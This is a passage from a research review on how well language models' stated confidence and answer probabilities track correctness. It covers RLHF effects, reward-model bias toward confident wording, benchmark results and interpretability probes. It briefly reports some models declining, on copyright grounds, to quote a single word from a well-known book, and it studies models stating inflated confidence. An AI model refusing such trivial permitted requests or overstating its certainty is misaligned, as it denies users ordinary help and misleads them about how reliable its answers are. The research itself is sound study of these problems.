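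A low correlation can mean that a model's ratings don't reflect its uncertainty, but it can also arise when either measure hardly varies. In large tuned models the answer probabilities were often close to 1, so they had little variation with which the ratings could correlate. The low correlation in small base models is easier to interpret because the lack of variation was mainly in their ratings.

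### How the answer probability is read

All these comparisons take the answer probability as given, but it depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They asked five tuned models short-answer questions from four datasets (20 model-dataset combinations) and had each model write a guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept the guesses and stated probabilities fixed and recomputed the probability of each guess after different prompts, using the length-corrected probability for guesses of several tokens.

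One prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:". Another was the original request for a short guess and its probability.

| Measure, averaged over 20 combinations | Stated confidence | Answer probability after the bare question | Answer probability after the original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones better than the first version of the answer probability does, but worse than the second. Under each of the two measures, the winner changed in 8 of the 20 combinations by more than chance would explain.

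The two versions had the same ECE, but the average answer probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original request. The first version was therefore mostly underconfident and the second always overconfident, so which has the lower error depends largely on how accurate the model is.

Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction to give only a short guess, and little came from the request for a probability. This is probably because the bare question allows replies in different forms, so the probability is spread over different wordings. The instruction removes most of these alternatives, and the probability then depends more on the model's uncertainty about the answer.

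Some studies compute the probability of the dataset's reference answer instead of the answer the model gave. After the original request, this substitution lowered the average probability from 0.73 to 0.27 and changed the ECE comparison by 0.22 on average. The resulting figure compares the probability of the reference answer with the correctness of the model's answer, so it isn't a calibration error for either.

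These problems are smaller when the model answers with a letter. In a multiple-choice version of the test, the winner never changed under AUROC, and only one change under ECE was too large to attribute to chance. The base-model results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are therefore less vulnerable to this criticism than comparisons on free text.

Kim and Kang also replaced the model's guess with answers they chose and had the model write only the probability. The reference answer received on average just 5.6 points more than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The two received the same probability in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received the higher one in 22%. Counting ties as half, the reference answer ranked higher 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Answers taken from unrelated questions received only 18% on average, so the models didn't assign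 high probabilities to every answer.

Near-equal numbers are partly reasonable here, because the test used questions that another model had got wrong, and the tested models answered only 24% of them correctly. Someone who doesn't know the bishop's birth year has no reason to prefer the right year to a plausible wrong one. But they should give both a low number, and the models gave the plausible wrong answers 76% on average. The models' numbers seem to depend much more on whether an answer is of the right kind than on whether it is true.

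The wording of an answer also affected its confidence score. On TriviaQA, the reference form of a correct answer scored 11 points higher than the first alternative form listed in the dataset, although both were correct. The reference form was usually the one the model would have written. When the experimenters used the alternative form, the correct answer scored slightly lower than the plausible wrong one.

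### Can base models follow the request?

Base models may state poor numbers because they don't treat the prompt as a request. When Kim and Kang repeated their test on the base versions of the five models, many replies didn't follow the required format. The usable share was 97% for one Qwen model but only 16% for Llama 3 8B and 12% for Ministral 3 8B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoided unusable replies by scoring every candidate percentage, but this produces a number even from a model that wouldn't have written one.

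In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) found support for this explanation. They gave four base models and their tuned versions a mixture of true and false statements. Stated confidence separated true statements from false ones better in the tuned versions, and so did the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asked whether the statement was true. Mahaut and colleagues attribute this to the tuned models being better at following instructions. They measured only how well the scores ranked true statements above false ones, so their results don't show whether tuning improved calibration.

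Failure to follow instructions can't fully explain the newer models' results. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a calibrated and informative P(True), which also requires it to respond to a question about a proposed answer. But "True or false?" is common in ordinary text, and requests to rate an answer from 0% to 100% are much rarer, so a model could handle the first but not the second.

The base-model results therefore rule out post-training as the only cause of the gap. They fit the argument that log loss calibrates the probability of "True" but not the content of a written percentage. They don't show that the percentages follow the simulated author, because none of these studies varied the author while holding the base model and questions fixed.

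An experiment could do this with worked examples, which also solve the format problem. It would start with a base model whose sampled agreement is calibrated, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for most base models on short answers. The prompt would contain perhaps twenty questions, each followed by the model's own answer and a percentage. In one version, every percentage would be 90% or more. In another, each would equal the model's sampled agreement on that question. The model would then answer new questions and write its percentages as ordinary sampled text.

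If stated confidence follows the simulated author, the first prompt should raise the percentages on new questions but barely change sampled agreement. The second prompt tests whether the model can state its own uncertainty when the context calls for it. If it can, its percentages should rise and fall with its sampled agreement across new questions. A third prompt, with percentages taken from a different model's sampled agreement, would be a control. If it worked just as well, the percentages would probably be tracking how hard a question is for models in general.

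Zhang and colleagues came closest to this design. They gave base models two examples with confidence scores and varied the scores. This changed the ratings the models gave, as expected if the models were imitating the examples, but the example scores did not measure the models' own uncertainty.

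## How post-training changes both readings

Base models already write badly calibrated percentages, but most people use post-trained models, and post-training changes both the answer probabilities and the stated confidence. Training with rewards shifts probability towards whichever answer scores best. Training on an assistant's dialogues replaces the many authors a base model imitates with one style that has its own habits of expressing certainty.

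### Rewarding the best answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred responses higher scores. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. For one prompt, let p₀(y) be the starting probability of response y and r(y) its reward. Training looks for the probabilities p that maximise

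Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / p₀(y)].

The second sum is a KL divergence, and β sets the weight of the penalty. By the same reasoning as for log loss, the maximum lies at

p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Log loss pulls the model towards the frequencies in a body of text. Here the only pull of that kind comes from the penalty, and without it the model would do best by always giving the top-scoring response.

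Suppose a calibrated model gives three candidate answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so over many such questions they are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. On a new question the model has no further information about which candidate is right, so the expected rewards are also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β at 0.2, the best probabilities are 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. The first candidate is still right only 60% of the time, so its probability is now 29 points too high, but the model's sampled answers are right 56% of the time instead of 46%.

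This concentration appears in the three pairs of base and tuned models that Proskurina and colleagues tested on three question sets. They measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the answer options, from 0 (everything on one option) to 1 (equal shares). The tuned model had a lower value than its base model in all nine combinations of model pair and question set. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, the value fell from 0.43 to 0.13 and the ECE of the answer probabilities rose from 0.04 to 0.21, while accuracy stayed at 72%. Published tuned models have usually gone through several kinds of post-training, so these pairs can't show that rewards were responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B does point to preference training, since fine-tuning on dialogues alone harmed calibration less.

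### One voice instead of many

In the mixture formula, the probability of a confidence phrase depends on which kinds of author could have written the context. After fine-tuning on thousands of dialogues in which the same kind of assistant always replies, the kind of author is already fixed, so the phrase's probability depends mainly on how that assistant talks. Fine-tuning with log loss trains the model to use these phrases as often as they occur in the example dialogues, but the people who wrote those dialogues knew different things from the model.

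Rewards can then shift how often the assistant uses each phrase too. Suppose it writes "I'm certain" in 20% of its answers and "I'm not sure" in the rest, and the reward model scores the certain version of any answer 0.6 higher, whether or not the answer is right. With β at 0.2 again, the odds of "I'm certain" are multiplied by e³, or about 20. They rise from 1:4 to 5:1, so the phrase now appears in 83% of answers.

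Post-training only partly shifts a model to a single voice. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o still states lower confidence when told to answer as a layman. But tuned models do vary less than base models. Proskurina and colleagues had each model write five explanations of its answer to the same question, and in all nine combinations the tuned model's explanations were more similar to one another than the base model's.

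### Answer probabilities before and after

The best-known evidence is a pair of calibration plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which show that GPT-4's answer probabilities were well calibrated before post-training and clearly less so afterwards. OpenAI also credits post-training with making the model more factual. In the worked example, too, accuracy improves as calibration gets worse.

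The changes that post-training makes to a model's parameters damage calibration more than the chat format does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran six tuned models on MMLU with and without the chat markers. Without them, the ECE of the answer probabilities was on average 0.13 higher than in the base versions. Adding the markers raised it by another 0.03, so most of the damage would remain if users dropped the format.

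### The study that favoured stated confidence

If post-training makes the answer probability less calibrated, the model's stated confidence may become the better guide. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that it often was in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They tested five tuned models on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA. Most of these models did not expose token probabilities, so what the paper calls the model's probability is the level of agreement among ten sampled answers. To state its confidence, the model gave a single guess and the probability that it was correct in one prompt format. In another, it gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the highest.

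The table gives calibration errors averaged over the three question sets.

| Model | Sampled agreement | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Claude 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 2 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

With one guess, stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, mostly by a modest margin. The large gains came from asking for four guesses. Tian and colleagues compare this to psychologists' advice that overconfident people consider why they might be wrong. The gains may also have a simpler cause, since a model that has to divide 100% among four competing answers can rarely give the first one 95%.

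Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, so its values shouldn't be compared with those from other studies. They also sampled the Claude models with a default setting that discards unlikely tokens, which makes repeated answers agree more often than they would if sampled from the full output distribution.

Stated confidence had a much smaller advantage in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The paper measures this by how accurate a model remains as its least confident answers are dropped. One-guess stated confidence beat sampled agreement in 8 of 15 combinations. It won 4 of 5 on TruthfulQA, where sampled answers can agree on a popular misconception, and 4 of 10 on the other two datasets.

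This result fits the argument about log loss better than it seems to. Tian and colleagues had no stated confidence from base models, so their comparison can't show whether post-training improved the calibration of stated confidence or only worsened that of the answer probability. Proskurina and colleagues' pairs of base and tuned models can separate these effects. Averaged over the nine combinations, tuning lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.31 to 0.25 and raised that of the answer probability from 0.05 to 0.13. The gap between the two shrank by about 0.15, and more than half of that came from the answer probability getting worse. In these small models, stated confidence at best tied with the answer probability on calibration.

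Worse token probabilities can't fully explain why GPT-4's stated confidence compared well. When it gave a single guess with a numerical confidence, its calibration error on TriviaQA was only 0.02, which is low in absolute terms. It also chose markedly weaker confidence phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two datasets. Its post-training or its size had made its stated confidence vary with the kind of question.

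### A study with the opposite result

In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) found the probabilities more reliable than verbalized confidence. They gave four tuned models factual questions that people had typed into Google and asked for a short answer followed by "certain" or "uncertain". They also computed the length-corrected probability of each answer and counted the answer as certain if that probability passed a cut-off. Each method scored a point when it rated a right answer as certain or a wrong one as uncertain.

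| Model | Accuracy | Score, words | Score, probability | Score for always "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 30% | 45% | 73% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 30% | 63% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 40% | 52% | 66% | 60% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 42% | 53% | 67% | 58% |

The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the accuracies. A model that called every answer uncertain would have done better than the verbalized confidence in all four cases, and come within 3 points of the probabilities for the two smaller models.

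The two studies are compatible. Ni and colleagues chose each model's probability cut-off using the correct answers to a fifth of the questions. If post-training has raised all the probabilities, a higher cut-off cancels the increase. They made no such correction to the verbalized confidence. So Ni and colleagues mostly tested whether the probabilities still ranked answers usefully, while Tian and colleagues mostly tested whether their level was right. In the worked example, the probabilities end up at the wrong level but keep their order, so a question on which the model started at 0.9 still ends up above one on which it started at 0.6.

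Verbalized confidence also correlated only weakly with token probabilities across individual questions from this set. The rank correlation was between 0.22 and 0.37, where 1 would mean that both ranked the questions in the same order.

### Reward models that prefer confident wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether reward models cause tuned models to sound overconfident. They took pairs of responses from a standard test set and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each response. In some comparisons, both responses had the same text, but one had a random score of 7 to 10 and the other a random score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the higher confidence score, whether the response was good or bad.

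This shows a bias in the reward model, but a language model will learn it only if training gives it the chance. Leng and colleagues report that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their figures are more mixed. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested them on six question sets. When the models answered without written reasoning, the ECE of stated confidence rose in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, but for Llama it mostly fell, partly because its accuracy rose towards its confidence. The training prompts in this run never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's preference for high scores had little opportunity to influence the models.

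In a second run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask for a score, and calibration error was higher than before RLHF in 10 of 12 combinations. Llama's results look like those of a model that rates almost every answer 10 out of 10. It got 10.5% of the GSM8K problems right with an ECE of 0.895, and 50.3% of a set of counting problems right with an ECE of 0.497. In both cases, the ECE equals the share of wrong answers and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

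The third run kept these prompts and changed only the reward model. Leng and colleagues trained it further to prefer a high score on the better response of a pair and a low score on the worse one. The error was lower than in the second run in all 12 combinations, and for Llama on CommonsenseQA it fell from 0.22 to 0.12. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias matters, but the bias may not be the only cause, because the error on GSM8K was still 0.84 and the models were overconfident on hard questions before any RLHF.

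A further variant leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward itself. It adds

2 × (reward − running average) × (s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and the reward is the response's score without the confidence line. This cut Llama's error on CommonsenseQA to 0.05. But the term is linear in s, so a model that expects an above-average reward does best by stating 1, and otherwise by stating 0. It never pays to state 0.7. The adjustment is not a proper scoring rule, and it compares confidence with what the reward model likes, which may differ from what is true.

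### The same answer in the assistant's turn

Post-training also teaches a model to distinguish the assistant's words from the user's, and this distinction affects stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models MMLU questions with one option given as the answer, either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had already given it, or in the user's message. The table shows how much more confidence models stated in the same option when it was in the assistant's turn.

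| Measure | Six open-weight models, average | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +16 points | +8 points |
| Stated percentage | +18 points | +11 points |
| Stated phrase | +27 points | +22 points |

The size of the effect varied widely. For percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and under 2 in Llama 3.1 70B. The effect also appeared on mathematical problems, on TruthfulQA, and when the questions were asked without answer options.

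Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and suggest that the model trusts its own output because it must have been confident to give that answer. But the model hadn't given most of these answers, since the experimenters put every option in the assistant's turn, including those the model would never have picked. The extra confidence therefore comes from the answer's position in the text, as the game with the two boxes would lead one to expect. The model treats an answer in the assistant's turn as evidence about who wrote it, and the assistant in the training dialogues was usually right.

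The wording could explain part of the effect, because one prompt asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". But Tian and colleagues' results agree with the experiment. ChatGPT's error on TriviaQA was 0.07 when it gave its guess and probability in a single reply, and 0.13 when it was asked for the probability in a second turn, after the guess.

The finding suggests a simple remedy: paste the model's answer back as if the user had proposed it. This lowers the ECE by 0.18 on average for percentages. Some of that drop occurs because three of the four options are wrong, so anything that lowers the confidence scores brings them closer to the truth. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw no clear separation between right and wrong answers in the scores, so the remedy seems to reduce the model's confidence more than it improves its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

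### Was the answer probability ever confidence?

Most of these comparisons treat a tuned model's answer probability as a reading of its confidence. In their position paper *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that it never was one. They distinguish three tasks that are easy to confuse because they share the same possible answers. Their example is a biased coin, say one that lands heads 70% of the time.

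For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the right output depends on the task. If the task is to predict what people write about the coin, "heads" might get a probability of 80%, if writers favor heads. If the task is to choose a response that correctly calls the next toss, "heads" should get a probability of 1, because saying it only 70% of the time would lower the success rate from 70% to 58%. If the task is to report the probability of heads, the right output is "70%".

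Wagner and Abend say that a model's probability of generating an answer equals the chance that the answer is true only if the model's belief is correct and it samples answers in proportion to that belief. A good answerer deliberately violates the second condition. On this view, researchers make a "category error" when they find that a tuned model gives its answers more probability than their accuracy warrants and call this a calibration failure.

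The objection also applies to research on faithfulness. A standard example there is the question of when Mark Bils was born. A model might give the same date every time and add that it isn't sure. A faithfulness score based on repeated sampling penalizes this as needless hedging. Wagner and Abend see nothing wrong with it, because the date is the model's best guess and the hedge expresses doubt about whether that guess is right.

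Wagner and Abend also distrust the probabilities that come from plain text prediction. People rarely mention that a banana is yellow, because it is obvious, so language models lean towards calling bananas green. Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants a probability should ask the model to state one. The accurate answer to that request is the probability itself, so aiming for accuracy does not distort it. They concede that the probabilities today's models state are often badly calibrated, but they regard this as a shortcoming that ordinary post-training can reduce, whereas repairing the answer probabilities would mean changing the training data or the loss.

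They are largely right about tuned models. The model in the worked example gives its answer a probability of 0.89 because that earns the most reward. If it then said "60%", that statement would be true, but a faithfulness score would still deduct 0.29. Low faithfulness is therefore weaker evidence of a misreported inner state in a tuned model than in a base model. Still, a tuned model's probabilities can carry information about confidence even when their level is wrong. Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among GPT-3.5's samples identified its errors on GSM8K far better than its stated numbers did.

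The objection is harder to sustain for base models. Wagner and Abend accept that text prediction can yield the probabilities of events if the text faithfully reports outcomes that its writers saw, but they consider this uncommon. A quiz's answer key comes close, because the facts determine the next word. Consistent with this, P(True), an output probability of the kind Wagner and Abend reject, was much better calibrated in the base models of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues than written percentages, the kind of reading they recommend. The average ECE was 0.10 for P(True) and 0.39 for written percentages.

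Their argument explains what a stated probability ought to mean, but not why a model trained on log loss would state probabilities with that meaning. Rewarding good answers doesn't explain it either, unless the reward depends on how the stated probability compares with the truth.

### Stated confidence in newer models

Much of this evidence comes from models that are now old, and stated confidence has improved since. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The models ranged from Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, all of which now have successors. Each model gave an answer and a probability, which the benchmark scored with the Brier score. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time would score 0.1875.

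Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so these results partly reflect how much the models know. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, and it would have scored 0.143 if it had given 82.7% as its confidence in every answer. Its stated confidence must therefore distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

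The choice of questions made a good score easier to get. A quarter were calculations, which most of the models did well. Another quarter were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model can get most of the way to a good score on this half of the test by telling the two kinds of question apart and writing a high number for the calculations and 25% for the others, without any insight into its own gaps. The benchmark also counts a refusal as a random guess at 25%, which it penalizes less than a confident error. Some OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models benefited from this when they declined, mostly on copyright grounds, to quote a word from a well-known book.

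Progress has been uneven. Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing at 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested, had the worst score, 0.367. Nearly all its numbers were either close to 25% or above 80%. With more reasoning, GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but it worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. Models are usually overconfident, but Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

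Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, registered their analysis plan before testing 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across six question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from a law school entrance test and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. Ni and colleagues had found a similar pattern in ChatGPT, which said "certain" about 77% of its answers when asked to name a celebrity's parent and 44% when asked to name a parent's famous child. Its accuracy fell further, from 58% to 13%.

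Michael and colleagues wrote a test, LifeEval, to vary only difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the true probability. The models' stated probabilities averaged 34% for the 1-year range, where the true figure was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

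These averages hide a large difference between five models sold as reasoning models and six ordinary chat models.

| LifeEval measure | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Correlation of stated and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Numbers that are multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

In the third row, 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. Its average confidence was 80%, its average chance of being right was 53%, and it rounded every number to a multiple of 5%.

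For three of the chat models, Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with answer probability across the question sets. The errors were similar, though stated confidence often had slightly lower errors, much as Tian and colleagues had found. But the models had written out their reasoning before answering. Once the text contains "the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, however doubtful the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues therefore put little weight on the comparison.

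Reasoning models on LifeEval gave the best stated probabilities in any of these studies, but those probabilities concern a fact about the world, not the model's own accuracy. The life tables may have been in the training text, and a model that reasons before it answers can work out the probability from them. There is no similar table of how often a particular model answers a given kind of question correctly, such as the birth years of obscure bishops.

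## Whether stated confidence draws on an internal estimate of correctness

If a model's stated confidence in its own answers is accurate, the number must come from something inside the network. The argument about log loss doesn't rule that out. The main competing view is that a model evaluates its own answers and that its stated confidence reports the result.

### Judging answers in order to predict text

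The rival view starts from the same training loss. Text often includes reactions to answers, such as a teacher's tick or cross beside a pupil's sum, or a forum reply that says "No, it was 1815". A model predicts these reactions better if it estimates whether the preceding answer is correct, so log loss rewards making that estimate. Because the reaction often comes immediately, the estimate is most useful if the model forms it straight after the answer. When someone later asks an assistant how sure it is, the network may convert that earlier estimate into a number.

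On this view, poor calibration comes from noise and from bad conversion of the internal estimate into a stated number. There is some evidence that models have such an estimate. P(True) was both calibrated and informative in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, so text prediction alone had taught the model to judge answers fairly well. But P(True) and stated confidence are different outputs, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether that judgement affects the stated number.

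Each layer of a language model represents each token as several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that researchers fit to predict something from the activations, such as whether an answer is right. In activation steering, they add a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs and see how the output changes. In patching, they copy activations from one run into another to find which ones affect the output. A probe shows only that information is present in the activations, whereas steering and patching can show that the output depends on it.

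### A signal stored just after the answer

The best evidence for self-evaluation is *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They mainly studied the tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. The prompt showed the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with "Confidence:", and the model had to reply without reasoning. The model had answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

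A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break between the answer and the confidence request can depend on the question and the answer but not on the request. If the model evaluates an answer only when asked for its confidence, those activations should have no special role in the confidence it states.

The researchers built a steering direction by taking the difference between the model's average activations on 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and on 25 it had rated "No chance". Adding this direction at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was largest at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon also worked, but at later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

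In a patching test, replacing the answer's tokens with averages over many other answers lowered the stated confidence to the lowest phrase. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of that confidence, even though the answer's tokens were still replaced by averages.

The researchers tested whether the line break holds an estimate of confidence or just a copy of the answer, which later layers then evaluate. They took activations from the line break after a low-confidence answer and put them into a run with a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence had much less effect, so the activations seem to carry a level of confidence that can be moved from one question to another.

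In the last test, the researchers traced the route information took through the model by blocking attention between chosen pairs of token positions. Attention is the mechanism by which a model's computation at one token uses information from earlier tokens. The researchers used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, because the long one had more than a hundred tokens through which the information could travel.

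| Blocked connection | Stated digits that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Line break to answer | about 20% | 22 to 28 |
| Final colon to line break | about 21% | 30 to 36 |
| Final colon to question and answer | about 10%, the same as a control | none |

So the model gathers information from the answer at the line break and later retrieves it from there at the colon. It doesn't seem to go back to the question and answer when it writes the digit. But about four in five digits stayed the same when the researchers cut the main route, and they describe it as the dominant pathway rather than the only one. Similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, suggest that the mechanism is fairly general. In Magistral, disrupting the line break made no difference, probably because the written reasoning held the same information in many places. All three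 models had received post-training.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues also asked whether the stored signal merely summarises the answer's token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities, such as their average and their minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The researchers conclude that the model uses more than token probabilities to evaluate how well the answer fits the question.

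The stored signal is well supported, but the last inference is weaker. The extra 38% is variance in the model's stated confidence, which may be unrelated to whether the answer is right. The average token probability had an AUROC of 0.75 for correctness, slightly better than the stated confidence. If the stored signal predicted correctness better than token probability does, the stated confidence probably would too, unless the model lost much of the information in choosing a phrase.

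A model that imitated people's confidence would need a stored signal too. In the version of the bishop example where some posters guess, "I'm certain" follows 1812 far more often than 1815. To predict the phrase, a model has to take the year into account, which it can do as soon as it has read the year. The stored signal might then be a prediction of how sure the writer will sound.

### Standing by an answer and being right

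A later paper by the same lead author, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), helps identify the extra information. Eight tuned models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate prompt, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know".

The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. Answer probabilities showed no such difference. In the four models that answered without reasoning, ratings on the ten-phrase scale had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65 for correctness, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for answer probability.

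A gap like this could arise even if the ratings reflected only evidence about correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings predict its choices perfectly, even though some answers rated 90% are wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that answer probability could explain. The remainder still predicted the model's choices (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). In these models, the part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain seems to reflect a readiness to stand by the answer rather than further evidence that it is true.

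Probes in Gemma 4 31B gave similar results. Activations just after the answer, before any mention of withholding it, predicted the model's later choice about withholding with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Some of this difference is expected, since the same network makes the choice, whereas correctness depends on facts it may not have. Combining the model's ratings with its answer probabilities predicts correctness about as well as the probe did, so the probe found little evidence about correctness that the outputs didn't already contain.

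Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that push stated confidence up. They used tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then rated their answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second prompt that replaced it with the true answer. They measured the model's preference for high ratings over low ones in both prompts, and kept the cases where the true answer sharply lowered that preference.

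They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the drop. The 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. Most of the important parts were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across question sets. This overlap is consistent with a general habit of giving high ratings.

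The researchers tested whether this circuit responds to the truth. For one question, about Henry Feilden's occupation, they tried four replacements for Qwen's answer, "architect".

| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.5 |
| True answer in other words | political leader | −8.2 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.7 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | board game | −8.7 |

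The preference fell by nearly the same amount each time, so the drop depended on the answer no longer being the model's own. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit is largely insensitive to correctness. This holds for the cases they selected, but they selected them because the true answer had lowered confidence. In other cases the true answer raised confidence, and the circuit responsible shared none of its top ten components with the first. The experiment therefore doesn't show that stated confidence is insensitive to correctness in general.

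A model's preference for its own answer could still reflect its real uncertainty. If it says "architect" in nearly every sample, a high rating for "architect" and a low one for "politician" match how often it gives each answer. Both ratings are still wrong if the correct answer is "politician".

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

None of these experiments used base models, but Miao and Ungar (2026) did in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They argue that base models contain a good estimate of their own accuracy, but that their stated confidence does not reflect it.

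Their most detailed results come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They gave it questions without mentioning confidence, sampled 50 answers to each, and trained a probe to predict the share that were right. The probe's input was the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its output correlated with accuracy at r = 0.80. In a separate prompt, they asked the model how likely it was to solve a problem, without letting it try, and a second probe predicted the number the model stated.

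Each probe assigns a weight to every activation, so its weights form a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02, so the probes' directions are hardly more alike than random ones.

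Orthogonal directions don't prove that stated confidence is unrelated to the model's estimate of its accuracy. Suppose two activations, x and y, always rise and fall together. A probe that reads only x has the weights (1, 0), and one that reads only y has the weights (0, 1). The cosine between these weight vectors is 0, yet the probes' outputs always rise and fall together. A later layer can also use one signal to compute the other, since networks routinely read information from one direction and write a result to another.

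The two probes were also trained on different prompts, one of which called for a solution and the other for a rating. That alone could make their directions differ.

Miao and Ungar anticipate part of this objection by comparing sets of ten directions instead of single ones. The ten best directions for accuracy explained at most 5.6% of the variance in stated confidence, while the directions for stated confidence explained well over half. Deleting the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with at least 96% of its explanatory power. This is better evidence of separation than the cosine because it tests whether one signal predicts the other. But it covers only what a weighted sum can extract from the activations at one layer, and it does not test whether changing the accuracy signal would change the stated confidence.

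They did run such a test on the other direction, the one for stated confidence. Adding it as a steering vector raised the average confidence that base Llama 3.1 8B stated on maths problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. A vector taken from the base model also worked in the tuned version, so post-training had not removed or entirely rearranged this part of the network.

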